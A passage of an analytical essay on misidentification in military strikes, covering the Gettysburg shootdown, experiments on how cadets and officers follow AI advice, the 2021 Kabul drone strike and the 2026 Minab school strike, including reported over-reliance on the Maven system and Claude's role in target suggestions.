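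To support a diagnosis of confirmation bias, investigators would need to find someone who saw evidence that the aircraft was friendly and discounted it because he already believed the aircraft was a missile. Eyer's account comes close. He writes that at least one operator on the Gettysburg received a valid encrypted reply from the jet. The ship then shut down part of its radar for the helicopter, and when the radar detected the jet again, the crew identified it as a missile. Another operator recognized the jet by its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button, and the report got stuck in the computer. A woman on the carrier said over the air defense circuit that the jet was friendly, but she did not insist.

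If Eyer is right, the main problem was that people did not tell the captain what each of them knew. His account of the first operator is ambiguous. The operator may have reinterpreted a friendly reply to fit a belief in missiles, or he may not have realized that the new track was the aircraft he had already identified.

The calls to cease fire are ambiguous for a similar reason. TWZ reports that the crew ignored them or did not hear them. Ignoring them could be a sign of commitment to the first identification, while not hearing them would suggest crowded radio circuits. Recordings and interviews might show which happened, as they partly did for the Vincennes.

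### Equipment, training and fatigue

The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed to the shootdown, but its article describes malfunctions in the ship's IFF and the radar plane's radar. The other accounts of the investigation give equipment a large role. A Navy official told reporters that the IFF problem existed across the fleet, so it is hard to blame on careless maintenance aboard one cruiser. Working IFF would probably have saved the jet, since it could have identified the aircraft even to a crew that thought everyone had landed. But faulty equipment does not explain why the operators did not know about the faults, or why the carrier's staff gave no order once it had signs that the target was friendly.

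A lack of joint training explains more of those failures. The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident. A shortage of refueling ships had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days. One strike group official told investigators that the ships never got the chance to find out what did not work and try something else. People who have rarely worked together may not know whose job it is to report that aircraft are still returning.

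However, the investigators noted that the people on watch had already trained and certified in forceful backup. They knew they were supposed to speak up and still did not do it effectively, so repeating the instruction may not help much. More time together may also have limited value, because it helped teams in the Patriot experiments only on routine tasks. Still, how the carrier's aircraft return is routine knowledge, and more days at sea with the carrier could have taught it to the Gettysburg's crew.

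The evidence that fatigue contributed is weaker. According to a Business Insider article republished by Ubirata Online, the investigators thought crew fatigue may have contributed. This is plausible because the ship fired at about 02:25 local time, after hours of combat. But many of the operators had recently come on watch and may have been less tired than the people they replaced, although they knew less about the state of the equipment. Fatigue could have affected the captain more, but the published accounts do not report how long he had been awake.

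Of these causes, the false beliefs about IFF and returning aircraft explain the most with the fewest assumptions. Faulty equipment and a poor handover account for the belief about IFF, and poor planning accounts for the belief about returning aircraft. Confirmation bias may have made these beliefs harder to correct, but the public evidence can be explained without it.

### Accountability and changes

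Air Force Times and TWZ report that the Navy relieved Hodges in January 2025. The Washington Times writes that he left after a standard two-year tour and that the redacted report does not show whether the Navy removed him for cause. Eyer says more firmly that the Navy did not remove him for cause. The accounts may differ partly because the Navy also uses "relieved" for an ordinary change of command.

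The Navy has not published any other penalties. A senior official told reporters that the Navy had taken accountability actions "across all the operators involved" but felt no obligation to release the results. Kirk Lippold, a retired commander who led the destroyer USS Cole when al-Qaeda attacked it in 2000, told Task & Purpose that the public and lawmakers need to know the root causes and who was held accountable. Investigators found that, after accounts of the ejection appeared on social media, the aircrew were upset at the apparent lack of accountability and of action to prevent another such incident.

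Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who endorsed the investigation, accepted some of the blame. He wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk from the group's equipment problems and limited proficiency. He added that an accurate assessment would have encouraged "a questioning attitude and more effective backup".

According to TWZ, the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis system and started 15 training initiatives. Hakimzadeh also recommended sending the report to dozens of Navy units and commands. Shukla writes that, more immediately, the force sharply reduced flying and adopted more restrictive air defense procedures. Such restrictions can prevent another mistaken shot, but they may also weaken protection against real missiles, as the limits on Patriot did after the 2003 shootdowns. The published accounts include no test of whether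 the repairs and training have reduced misidentification.

### Kuwait, 2026

Three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, reportedly after a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired on them, although some early reports blamed a Patriot battery. Even if it were clear who fired, the losses would not be evidence about crew judgment without published findings on what the shooter saw, what controllers had told him and whether he had evidence that the jets were friendly.

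## An experiment with cadets and AI advice, 2025

After a shootdown, investigators rarely know what an operator believed just before he saw a machine's label. An experimenter can record a person's answer before and after the advice, and make the advice wrong on purpose. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin did this in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated members of the public, aged 25 or younger, who had done the same task in a 2022 survey.

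The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to adopt a wrong answer from an AI. Both groups also appeared to reject correct advice often, which the researchers call algorithm aversion. This is harder to interpret, because people who keep their first answer may distrust the algorithm or may be attached to that answer.

### Ten aircraft and a second chance

Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, judging by the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail.

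1. Each participant practiced on five aircraft with no time limit and learned after each one whether the answer was right.
2. In each of ten test rounds, the participant had 10 or 7 seconds to call the aircraft friendly or enemy. Part of the aircraft was hidden, and in the harder rounds one of the three features could be hidden completely.
3. A message then gave the opinion of an AI algorithm or a human analyst. It described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained for these conditions or as still in testing and training.
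4. The screen reminded the participant of the first answer, and the participant kept or changed it.

The experimenters decided at random whether the advice was right, so it was wrong about half the time. In one of the nine conditions, participants heard that their team could not reach them, and they had no chance to revise. The experiment used no real AI, although Defense One (2026) describes the error as trusting "a mistaken chatbot".

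### Two error rates from one experiment

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Predicted rate of following, when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row comes from a regression that used only trials with wrong advice. The other percentages seem to be based on all the easier rounds in which an AI gave advice, right or wrong. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice, there should be about 524 such trials, close to the 516 counted. If the advice was wrong in half of them, cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of about 258 trials, or 7.8 percent. The same calculation gives 18 percent for the public. The regression also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI, which can account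 for the small differences between these figures and the last row. The regression's 95 percent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public, do not overlap.

The figures for rejecting correct advice are less trustworthy. If the advice was correct in about 258 of the cadets' trials, they "rejected" it in 229, or 89 percent, which seems implausibly high. The count probably includes every trial in which the advice was correct and the answer stayed the same, even when the advice agreed with a correct first answer.

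The cadets may have rejected about half of the corrections they were offered, or about a quarter, depending on how many of their first answers were right. They had identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly. If they did as well in these rounds, they received correct advice that contradicted their answer about 59 times and kept their wrong answer about 30 times. If 85 percent of their first answers were right, they kept their wrong answer about 10 times out of 39.

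Kahn and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how often they rejected correct advice, and both groups did so far more often than they followed wrong advice. Neither comparison is reliable if the count includes cases of agreement. Cadets probably started with more correct answers than the public, so similar totals could hide a greater willingness to accept correction.

### Why the cadets followed less wrong advice

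Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets more discerning, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets scored about twice as high as the public on AI knowledge and were more doubtful about AI's accuracy. Among the public, those who thought AI was more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by about 27 percentage points, while among cadets, those who disagreed outnumbered those who agreed by about seven points.

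But in the regression, being a cadet significantly predicted whether someone would follow wrong advice, while knowledge of AI and opinions about it did not. The cadets may have had some other advantage, such as general military training, greater effort or more skill at the task.

Skill is a plausible explanation because the public got only 52 percent of the practice aircraft right, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice that seems more accurate than chance. The regression adjusts for practice scores, but a score based on five aircraft is a rough measure of skill, so the adjustment may be incomplete.

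The cadets all attended one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries and answered three years earlier, before the release of ChatGPT. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap matters little because the aircraft task did not change, but attitudes toward an AI adviser could have. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 volunteered, and they received a small amount of course credit.

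### Distrust of the machine or attachment to the answer

Algorithm aversion means rejecting an algorithm's advice in favor of one's own judgment despite evidence that the algorithm is more reliable. Confirmation bias can produce the same behavior, but it would also lead a person to resist a colleague's contrary report.

Keeping the first answer can also be reasonable. A person whose errors are independent of the adviser's should switch only when the adviser is more likely to be right. Someone who is 77 percent sure should therefore ignore contrary advice from a source that is right 70 percent of the time. The advice in this experiment was right about half the time, so it contained no information. A cadet who ignored all of it would have been no less accurate, but the researchers would have recorded algorithm aversion whenever the advice was correct. The cadets did not know how accurate the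 advice was, so the results can't show whether they trusted it too little.

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the system from other reasons for not switching, such as confidence in the first answer. The final screen also reminded cadets of that answer, which may have encouraged them to keep it. How often cadets changed their answers did not differ significantly between AI and human advisers, which is evidence against a specific distrust of algorithms. Cadets changed their answers significantly more often when the message described the adviser as well tested.

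A better design would measure participants' confidence before and after the advice. During practice, they would learn that the human and the AI were each right 80 percent of the time, so advice from either should have a likelihood ratio of 4. The advice would sometimes agree with their first answer and sometimes contradict it. The table shows how confident a participant who began 70 percent sure would report being afterward, if each bias reduced the ratio to 1.5 for the advice it affected.

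| | Human agrees | AI agrees | Human disagrees | AI disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 90% | 90% | 37% | 37% |
| Distrust of algorithms | 90% | 78% | 37% | 61% |
| Attachment to the first answer | 90% | 90% | 61% | 61% |

Either bias could explain why a participant refuses an AI's correction, but the two would produce different results in the other columns. The experimenters could also give half of the participants the advice before asking for any answer, to test whether stating an answer creates the attachment.

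The same reasoning applies to the Vincennes, which Kahn and colleagues cite as a case of algorithm aversion. They write that the crew rejected a correct identification by Aegis, but Aegis had not identified the aircraft as an airliner. The crew also accepted the military code from the ship's query box, and people who distrusted machines in general should have doubted that too. If the crew was biased, attachment to the F-14 identification is a better explanation than algorithm aversion, because it would explain why they accepted one machine's reading and discounted another's.

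### Nine thousand adults

The public sample came from a larger survey of 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the survey and appeared in a journal in 2024. Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time after receiving advice.

Horowitz and Kahn combined measures of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index. With other factors held at their averages, people at the bottom of the index had a 20 percent probability of changing their answer on an AI's advice. The probability peaked at 25 percent in the middle and fell to 16 percent at the top. The researchers conclude that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little rely on it too much, and well-informed people strike a better balance.

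The curve shows how readily people changed their answers, but changing an answer is an error only when the advice is wrong, so the accuracy of the changes is a more direct measure of judgment. Among people with little confidence in their own ability, the accuracy of switches made on an AI's advice rose with their AI background, from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent. When those with the least AI background switched, they were about as likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one as to correct a mistake.

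The survey also offers some evidence that people distrusted algorithms in particular. Participants with perfect practice scores changed their answers about 20 percent of the time on the advice of a well-tested AI and 16 percent for an AI still in training. The rate was about 24 percent for a well-tested human analyst, whatever the participant's own score. Attachment to the first answer would not by itself explain why the participants with the best scores changed their answers more often for a human. However, the differences are small, and the cadets did not show a similar preference.

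### From a quiz to a crew

The cadets gave an answer before they saw the AI's advice, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw a missile symbol at the start and had not already made its own identification. Committing to an answer may make a person harder to mislead as well as harder to correct, so the cadets' low error rate is weak evidence about operators who see the machine's label first.

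The design also could not test whether people fail to act when a system gives no alert, because participants who received no advice could not revise their answers. The absence of friendly replies, a different kind of missing signal, helped mislead the crew of the Gettysburg.

Each cadet worked alone. If five operators received the same wrong advice and each had an independent 8.3 percent chance of following it, the chance that at least one did would be 35 percent. In a crew, that person might announce the wrong label and others might repeat it. The cadets also faced no danger and no consequences for mistakes. Kahn and colleagues recommend testing sergeants and experienced officers. They also suggest team experiments on procedures that require personnel to trust an algorithm more than it deserves.

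### Cadets with a gunsight and officers approving strikes

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, tested 81 Australian officer cadets in August and September 2024. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds through the sight of a remotely controlled gun and decided whether to shoot a person who approached or walked past friendly troops. The person might be holding a weapon, a camera or a phone. Some clips had labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

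The labels had no significant effect on whether cadets made the right decision. The researchers had warned the cadets that labels could be inaccurate, which may explain why they relied on what they saw themselves. The researchers did not ask for an answer before showing the labels, so the cadets had no stated answer to defend, although they may have already formed an impression. With only 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

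In one set of clips, cadets were much less likely to decide correctly when the person held a camera than when he held a rifle. The briefing had described a hostile area where civilians also carried weapons, which may have led the cadets to expect a threat. The label results are averages over all clips in a set, so they do not show whether a correct label helped when the object was a camera.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes two experiments with a replica of an AI system used in military targeting. The 2,015 participants were all Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Yahli Shereshevsky, a law scholar, ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. In the essay *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike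 when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

This comparison varied the source of the recommendation, so it is better evidence of distrust of algorithms than the West Point figure. The distrust may concern responsibility as much as accuracy, since an officer could believe a machine's identification and still hesitate to kill civilians on that basis. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. Officers could also trust both the AI and human officers too much, even if they approve the AI's recommendations less often. Detailed information that closes this gap improves decisions only if it helps officers tell good recommendations from bad ones, and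 a higher approval rate does not show that it does.

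## The strikes on Kabul in 2021 and Minab in 2026

Officers who approve strikes on ground targets usually have more time than an air defense crew, but the extra time prevents a mistake only if somebody uses it to test the identification. In August 2021, American forces watched a white Toyota in Kabul for eight hours and then destroyed it, believing it carried a bomb. The driver was an aid worker bringing water home to his family. In February 2026, two American cruise missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Officials who described the Pentagon's inquiry to reporters said the target record still listed the site as a military facility, years after a wall had gone up between the school and the naval base next door.

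### Eight hours behind a white Toyota

On 26 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Kabul, a suicide bomber at the airport killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghans. General Kenneth McKenzie of U.S. Central Command (2021) described what followed in a briefing. In the 36 hours before the strike, leaders at the airport and the strike cell, the team that ran the surveillance and the attack, received more than 60 reports of imminent threats from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State. The reports repeatedly mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. Other intelligence pointed to a compound where ISIS-K was supposedly planning attacks, and as many as six Reaper drones watched it on the morning of 29 August.

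McKenzie gave this timeline, in local time:

- **8:52 am.** A white Corolla arrived at the compound. Two men got out, met a third and took a bag from him.
- **9:05.** The car picked up another man with a bag.
- **9:35.** It stopped at what the military later learned was the office of Nutrition and Education International, an American aid organization.
- **11:19.** Three men unloaded bags and jugs there. At about this time, US forces received intelligence that an ISIS-K cell leader in Kabul was dropping off supplies.
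- **12:11 pm.** The car stopped at another office building, where it stayed for more than an hour.
- **2:00.** It returned to the aid office. Men loaded the trunk, and the car left at 3:47.
- **4:11 to 4:39.** It dropped off its passengers one after another.
- **4:51.** It backed into a walled courtyard about three kilometers from the airport, the closest it had come all day.
- **4:53.** A Hellfire missile hit it.

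The missile killed seven children and three men, including the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for the aid organization. The Center for Civilians in Conflict lists their names and ages, and the youngest was two.

McKenzie said that this was "not a rushed strike", but later in the same briefing he spoke of "extreme time pressure". The two statements can be reconciled. Eight hours is a long time to watch one car, but planned strikes on suspected militants often follow days of surveillance to establish a person's routine. A few days of watching Ahmadi would probably have shown that he drove colleagues to work.

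Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* points out that Corollas are the most common vehicles in Afghanistan, so the identification depended heavily on the compound. Suppose the warning was right, and one attacker's white Corolla and 200 harmless ones drove through the area that day. A white Corolla picked at random would have a 1 in 201 chance of being the attacker's. If the attacker was sure to stop at the compound and only two harmless drivers did, a white Corolla that stopped there would have a 1 in 3 chance. If the drones were watching the wrong house, stopping there would be no evidence that a car was the attacker's, and the chance would still be 1 in 201.

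They may well have been watching the wrong house. McKenzie maintained that the compound belonged to ISIS-K and said that rockets were launched from it at the airport the next day. But Khan (2023), in *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul*, reports that Central Command's own investigation placed the rocket launch about 200 meters away, and that the house was the home of Ahmadi's boss. Reporters from the New York Times, which published Khan's article, identified the vehicle that launched the rockets as a white Toyota. The warnings therefore seem to have been right about the kind of car and roughly right about the place and date. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, who later reviewed the strike, thought the failure was in "the correlation of that intelligence to a specific house", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

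### How errands became evidence

The New York Times sued for Central Command's investigation and obtained 66 partly redacted pages. They show how analysts interpreted particular acts, something investigators of the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns mostly had to infer. The table's last column draws on the Times' own reporting and the military's later conclusions.

| What the drones showed | How the analysts or the strike cell took it | What was probably happening |
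|---|---|---|
| A stop at the compound | Contact with ISIS-K | Ahmadi was collecting a laptop from his boss's house |
| A computer bag changing hands | A reminder of the airport bomber, who had used such a bag | The laptop was in it |
| Men loading the trunk at the aid office | Explosives | Ahmadi was taking water home |
| A route with many stops | An attempt to avoid cameras | He was driving colleagues around |
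| A man shutting the gate behind the car | Part of the attack plot | Ahmadi had come home |

Analysts also judged that a package loaded earlier in the day contained explosives because of its "careful handling and size". A bomber would handle a bomb carefully, but people also carry laptops and heavy containers carefully. Careful handling therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly change the estimated probability that a package contains explosives.

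Small errors in that ratio compound during a long surveillance. Suppose the analysts began with a probability of 0.1 that the car was an attacker's and then watched eight unremarkable acts. If each act is truly 1.2 times as likely from an attacker, and the acts are independent, the probability rises to 0.32. If the analysts treat each as twice as likely from an attacker, it rises to 0.97. In this example, another hour of watching would make them more confident but no better informed. Rabin and Schrag's biased observer has the same problem because he misreads contrary signals, whereas the analysts in Kabul mostly gave weight to acts that meant very little.

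The report of a cell leader dropping off supplies arrived while men were unloading jugs from the car, and that coincidence probably deserved some weight. But many people in a large city deliver things late on a weekday morning, so the match would have been much stronger evidence if the report had named a street. The NZ Herald, carrying the New York Times' account, notes that commanders did not know at the time that the building was an aid office. If they had known, the scene would have looked like an ordinary delivery.

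Some of the drone footage was evidence against an attack. The car stopped at a Taliban checkpoint, entered a shopping mall's parking garage and took its passengers home before it went near the airport. This did not rule out an attack, since an attacker might also drop off helpers first. But the analysts described the route as "consistent with" ISIS-K's instructions to avoid cameras, and a great many routes would fit that description.

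A more direct warning came near the end, when new intelligence indicated that the airport attack would be delayed until the next day, according to one person interviewed for Central Command's investigation. Khan reports that personnel still worried about losing the target. They had some reason to worry, because the car was now behind walls that might protect people in the street, and McKenzie thought it could reach the airport's edge in moments. But a delay in the attack made waiting more valuable. The strike cell had several drones, and watching the parked car for another hour would have been dangerous only if the car could have left the courtyard and reached a crowd before anyone could stop it.

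### Two minutes in the courtyard

The strike cell had eight hours to work out what the car was, but only about two minutes to see who was in the courtyard. McKenzie said the cell reported two adult men, one inside the car and one outside, and was convinced there were no civilians in the area. Reviewers who rewatched the video found a few partly hidden figures moving in the compound.

The inspector general's team found signs of a child in the footage from two minutes before the launch. *'Evidence of a Child' Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* (Lambert, 2021) quotes the inspector general as saying that this was "100% not obvious" and that "You have to be looking for it." He later told the New York Times, according to Just Security, that the video showed two children and four adults with nine seconds left, although he still thought the children were easy to miss.

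His reviewers knew that children had died and so knew what to look for, which makes their success weak evidence that the strike cell was careless. But the same point can be used to criticize the strike cell's procedures. Just Security asks why, after two decades of strikes that had killed children, nobody trained for the task was searching the picture for them. *Fighting assumptions*, in The Strategist, makes the sharper objection that the explanation implies a check for civilians that isn't set up to find children. Someone whose only job was to look for civilians would not have needed hindsight, and could have searched without having any opinion about the car.

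Khan reports that the CIA, operating another drone outside military control, saw children, possibly in the car, moments before impact. Just Security, drawing on reports by CNN and the New York Times, says that the CIA's analysts were in a different place from the strike cell and that their information did not reach the operators in time. Even the military's own supporting teams could add context only by typing it into a secure chat. Central Command's investigation recommended better coordination, but the released pages do not mention what the CIA saw.

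Missing evidence was therefore part of the failure in Kabul. The strike cell misjudged the errands it watched, but it also never received the CIA's observation and never learned whose office the car kept visiting.

### The inspector general's findings

Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin wanted a review from outside the chain of command, so he gave the task to General Said. Said's staff interviewed 29 people under oath, including 22 who took part directly in the strike. His report is classified, but the Pentagon's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), a two-page fact sheet on the civilian casualties, gives his conclusions. He concluded that the people involved genuinely believed the car was an imminent threat, and that the deaths resulted from "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". He found no violation of law, including the law of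 war, and Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) adds that he found no individual conduct amounting to criminal negligence. He called the failure an "aggregate process breakdown".

The fact sheet calls the use of the rules of engagement understandable given "the information available at the time" and the very high perceived threat. The Navy applied a stricter test to the captain of the Gettysburg, judging him partly on what he could have found out about his own ship. Under that test, the strike cell would also have had to explain why it had not identified an American aid organization's office in a city where US forces had operated for twenty years.

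The general recommended procedures to reduce confirmation bias, better sharing of information during a strike, and a review of how strike teams check for civilians. According to Just Security, the procedures included red teams. He limited these recommendations to hurried, defensive strikes in cities and left discipline to the chain of command. John Kirby, the Pentagon's spokesman, later said he expected no "issues of personal accountability", Good Morning America reported.

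The evidence for confirmation bias is stronger here than in the other cases, because the analysts' interpretations are on record and the known mistakes favor the same conclusion. Random mistakes would probably have included some in the other direction, such as an analyst noticing something suspicious and dismissing it. However, journalists and investigators had more reason to publicize the mistakes that led to the strike. Hina Shamsi, a lawyer for the victims' families, told the Times that military personnel "saw what they wanted to see".

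The main alternative explanation is that 60 warnings and a recent massacre justified a strong suspicion, and that reasonable people with that suspicion would have struck. The suspicion can explain why the strike cell kept tracking the car after one or two innocent stops, but not why the analysts became more certain when they saw a carefully carried box. An unbiased analyst who started with the same suspicion would have ended the day about as suspicious, or less so after hearing that the attack had been postponed.

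Ignorance also explains part of the mistake. An analyst who doesn't know that a building is an aid office can't count it in the driver's favor, however fair-minded he is. Outsiders can't tell how much weight the inspector general gave to ignorance and to bias. Vergun, in *Air Force Official Briefs Media on Deadly Drone Strike in Kabul*, reports that the inspector general said he could not release the full report because the methods and sources were classified. The Strategist also argues that a focus on mental shortcuts neglects the assumptions a strike cell uses to interpret what it sees. That criticism is compatible with the finding, because the assumption that a particular house belonged to ISIS-K made the shortcuts look reasonable.

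The military stood by its identification of the car after the emergency had passed. According to the released statements, several members of the strike team learned within 20 minutes that analysts had seen possible civilian casualties, and within three hours analysts had concluded that three children were dead. Central Command still said later that day that it had "no indications" of civilian casualties. A large fireball seemed to confirm that the car had held explosives, but the military later concluded that a propane tank had most likely caused it. Three days after the strike, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it "righteous". McKenzie acknowledged the mistake on 17 September, a week after the New York Times published its own investigation.

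Officials were not facing an imminent car bomb threat during those 19 days, so time pressure can't be the only reason the mistake lasted. They also had a motive to defend a strike they had announced as a success, which makes it hard to tell how far their defense of it reflected sincere belief.

### The school at Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school stood on the same block as buildings of the Revolutionary Guard's navy, one of the main targets of the American attack on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The death toll is uncertain. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, puts it at more than 150, including at least 123 children. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites Iranian state media's figure of 168 children and 14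 teachers. In March, The New York Times (2026) quoted Iranian officials as saying that at least 175 people had died. An Iranian-American journalist told Fox News that all the figures then available came from sources linked to the Iranian government (*Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, 2026).

The school operated openly in a building that had once been part of the base. The building was fenced off between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images then showed that the nearby watchtowers were gone and three public entrances had opened, and they also showed a sports field painted on the asphalt and blue and pink walls. Bloomberg's reporters found that most of the dividing walls and entrances were in place by 2017.

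None of this changed the target record. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains the military's main database of potential targets, sent Central Command data with a code that still marked the building as a military target, according to people briefed on the early findings. Officers there used the data to set the missile's coordinates. When such data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to check it against newer images or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which studies satellite imagery. People briefed on the investigation told the Times in March that it was not yet clear who had failed to do this, or why.

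The Times compares the strike with the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which killed three people. The CIA had wrongly identified the embassy as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. When two organizations handle a record, each can reasonably expect the other to have checked it, so an error can get past both without anyone weighing the evidence.

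### A note in the wrong system

At least one analyst had noticed the change. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarizing a Los Angeles Times report, says that the analyst recorded it in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool that had no connection to MIDB, the official target database. At least two other intelligence databases had never been connected to MIDB either. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, was years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office had pointed out problems with it in 2020.

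This is a more extreme case of unshared information than Stasser and Titus's experiment, in which the students could talk to one another. The analyst at Minab had entered the information in a system that the planners did not consult, and seven years later may not have known that anyone was about to use the old record.

Three sources described a second failure to CNN, according to The New Arab's account of CNN's report. They said that the target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officials bypassed repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency". If this is correct, somebody did receive contrary evidence, but it was weak. Such an alert indicates only that a label may be out of date, not that the site is a school, and hundreds of sites may have carried the same alert.

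Such alerts deserve attention even when most of the labels are still correct. Suppose one military site in 1,000 changes to civilian use each year. A record that nobody has checked for ten years then has about a 1 percent chance of being wrong, so a list of 1,000 such records would include about ten civilian sites. An officer who dismisses every alert because each record is probably correct will be right about 99 times in 100, but will leave those civilian sites on the target list.

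The Decoder also cites a New York Times finding that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. Pictures from about 2019 should already have shown the walls, entrances and painted play area, so their age alone would not explain the mistake. An analyst may have used the pictures only to place the coordinates, without asking what the building was for. The image may have been older than reported, or too coarse to show these details. Or someone may have looked at a playground labelled as a naval facility and noticed nothing unusual, possibly because of confirmation bias. The Decoder reports that people reviewed the building several times without updating the record, but not what those reviewers looked at.

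The Pentagon's findings might settle this, but it has not published them. It announced a formal command investigation in March, led by a general from outside Central Command. In September, officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for several months, and the US government had still not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike. Nearly everything known about the inquiry comes from people who spoke anonymously about parts of it.

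In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and said that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the finding is not binding. A White House spokeswoman rejected the finding and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

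### What Maven did, and what people expected of it

The Maven Smart System, software made by the American company Palantir, combines more than 150 sources of data to help commanders choose targets and coordinate attacks. In the sequence the military calls the kill chain, Maven comes after the original intelligence and before the reviews by lawyers, targeting specialists and commanders. The Minab site was entered into Maven with its old classification, and Maven listed it as one of the recommended targets for the first day.

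People involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven. Staff reportedly expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, although the people interviewed did not know why. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true, because software can work as its contract requires while its users believe it does more.

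If staff did hold that belief, they made an error of omission, one of the two forms of automation bias. The size of the error depends on how much the absence of a flag lowered the chance that a record was out of date. Suppose 100 of 1,000 records are out of date. If the software flagged 90 of those and no others, ten of the 910 unflagged records (1.1 percent) would be out of date. If it made no such check, the rate among unflagged records would still be 10 percent, and a planner who expected the check would underestimate the risk by a factor of about nine.

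This account differs from CNN's. CNN's sources say that staff waited for a warning that never came, while The New Arab's say that officials bypassed warnings they received. The two accounts may describe different people or different software, since The New Arab does not say that the platform with the alerts was Maven. Adding alerts would help staff who were waiting for one, but would do little about officials who override them to save time.

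Reports also differ on the role of Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic that was connected to Maven. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reports that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Both might be describing the same work, since a list of points of interest could become a list of proposed targets with little change. Neither report shows that Claude selected the school, or that a planner working without Claude would have left the school off the target list. The database had labeled the site a military facility long before anyone connected a language model to it.

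In March, officials told the Times that the mistake was probably ordinary human error and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. By September, people involved in the inquiry were listing overreliance on AI among several causes. Both accounts could be true. A person failed to update a record, and staff who trusted the software may then have missed a chance to catch the error.

### Misread evidence and missing evidence

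In Kabul, the people deciding on the strike saw the contrary evidence in real time and misread it. According to current reporting, those deciding on the Minab strike did not know that the building was a school. A planner who sees only "naval facility" in the record can approve the strike without favoring one hypothesis over another, because he has only one to consider.

Confirmation bias has not been established as a cause at Minab. Investigators would need to show that someone who had the picture of the playground, the 2019 note or a similar sign gave it too little weight because of the existing label. Of the evidence reported so far, the bypassed alerts come closest to showing this, but an officer may skip a check to save time without believing that it would have supported his judgment.

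The difference affects which safeguards would help. Before the Kabul strike, a reviewer who had not been told that the Corolla belonged to ISIS-K might have watched the same video and seen a man running errands. Without a recent image, a public map or the analyst's note, a similar reviewer of the Minab target record would have read "naval facility" like everyone else. Connecting the databases might have saved the school, but a better database would not have stopped the analysts in the Kabul case from treating a box as a bomb unless it included the aid office's address.

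### A thousand targets in a day

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours. The school could not move, so planners could have postponed that strike for a day to check a new image without the site itself endangering any Americans. The time pressure came from the number of targets. Officials told Bloomberg that the administration's demand for an overwhelming opening attack had left less time to finalize them.

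The effect is easy to calculate. Imagine 20 analysts who each work 12 hours, which gives 240 working hours in a day.

| Targets to check in a day | Time available for each |
|---|---|
| 20 | 12 hours |
| 240 | 1 hour |
| 1,000 | 14 minutes |

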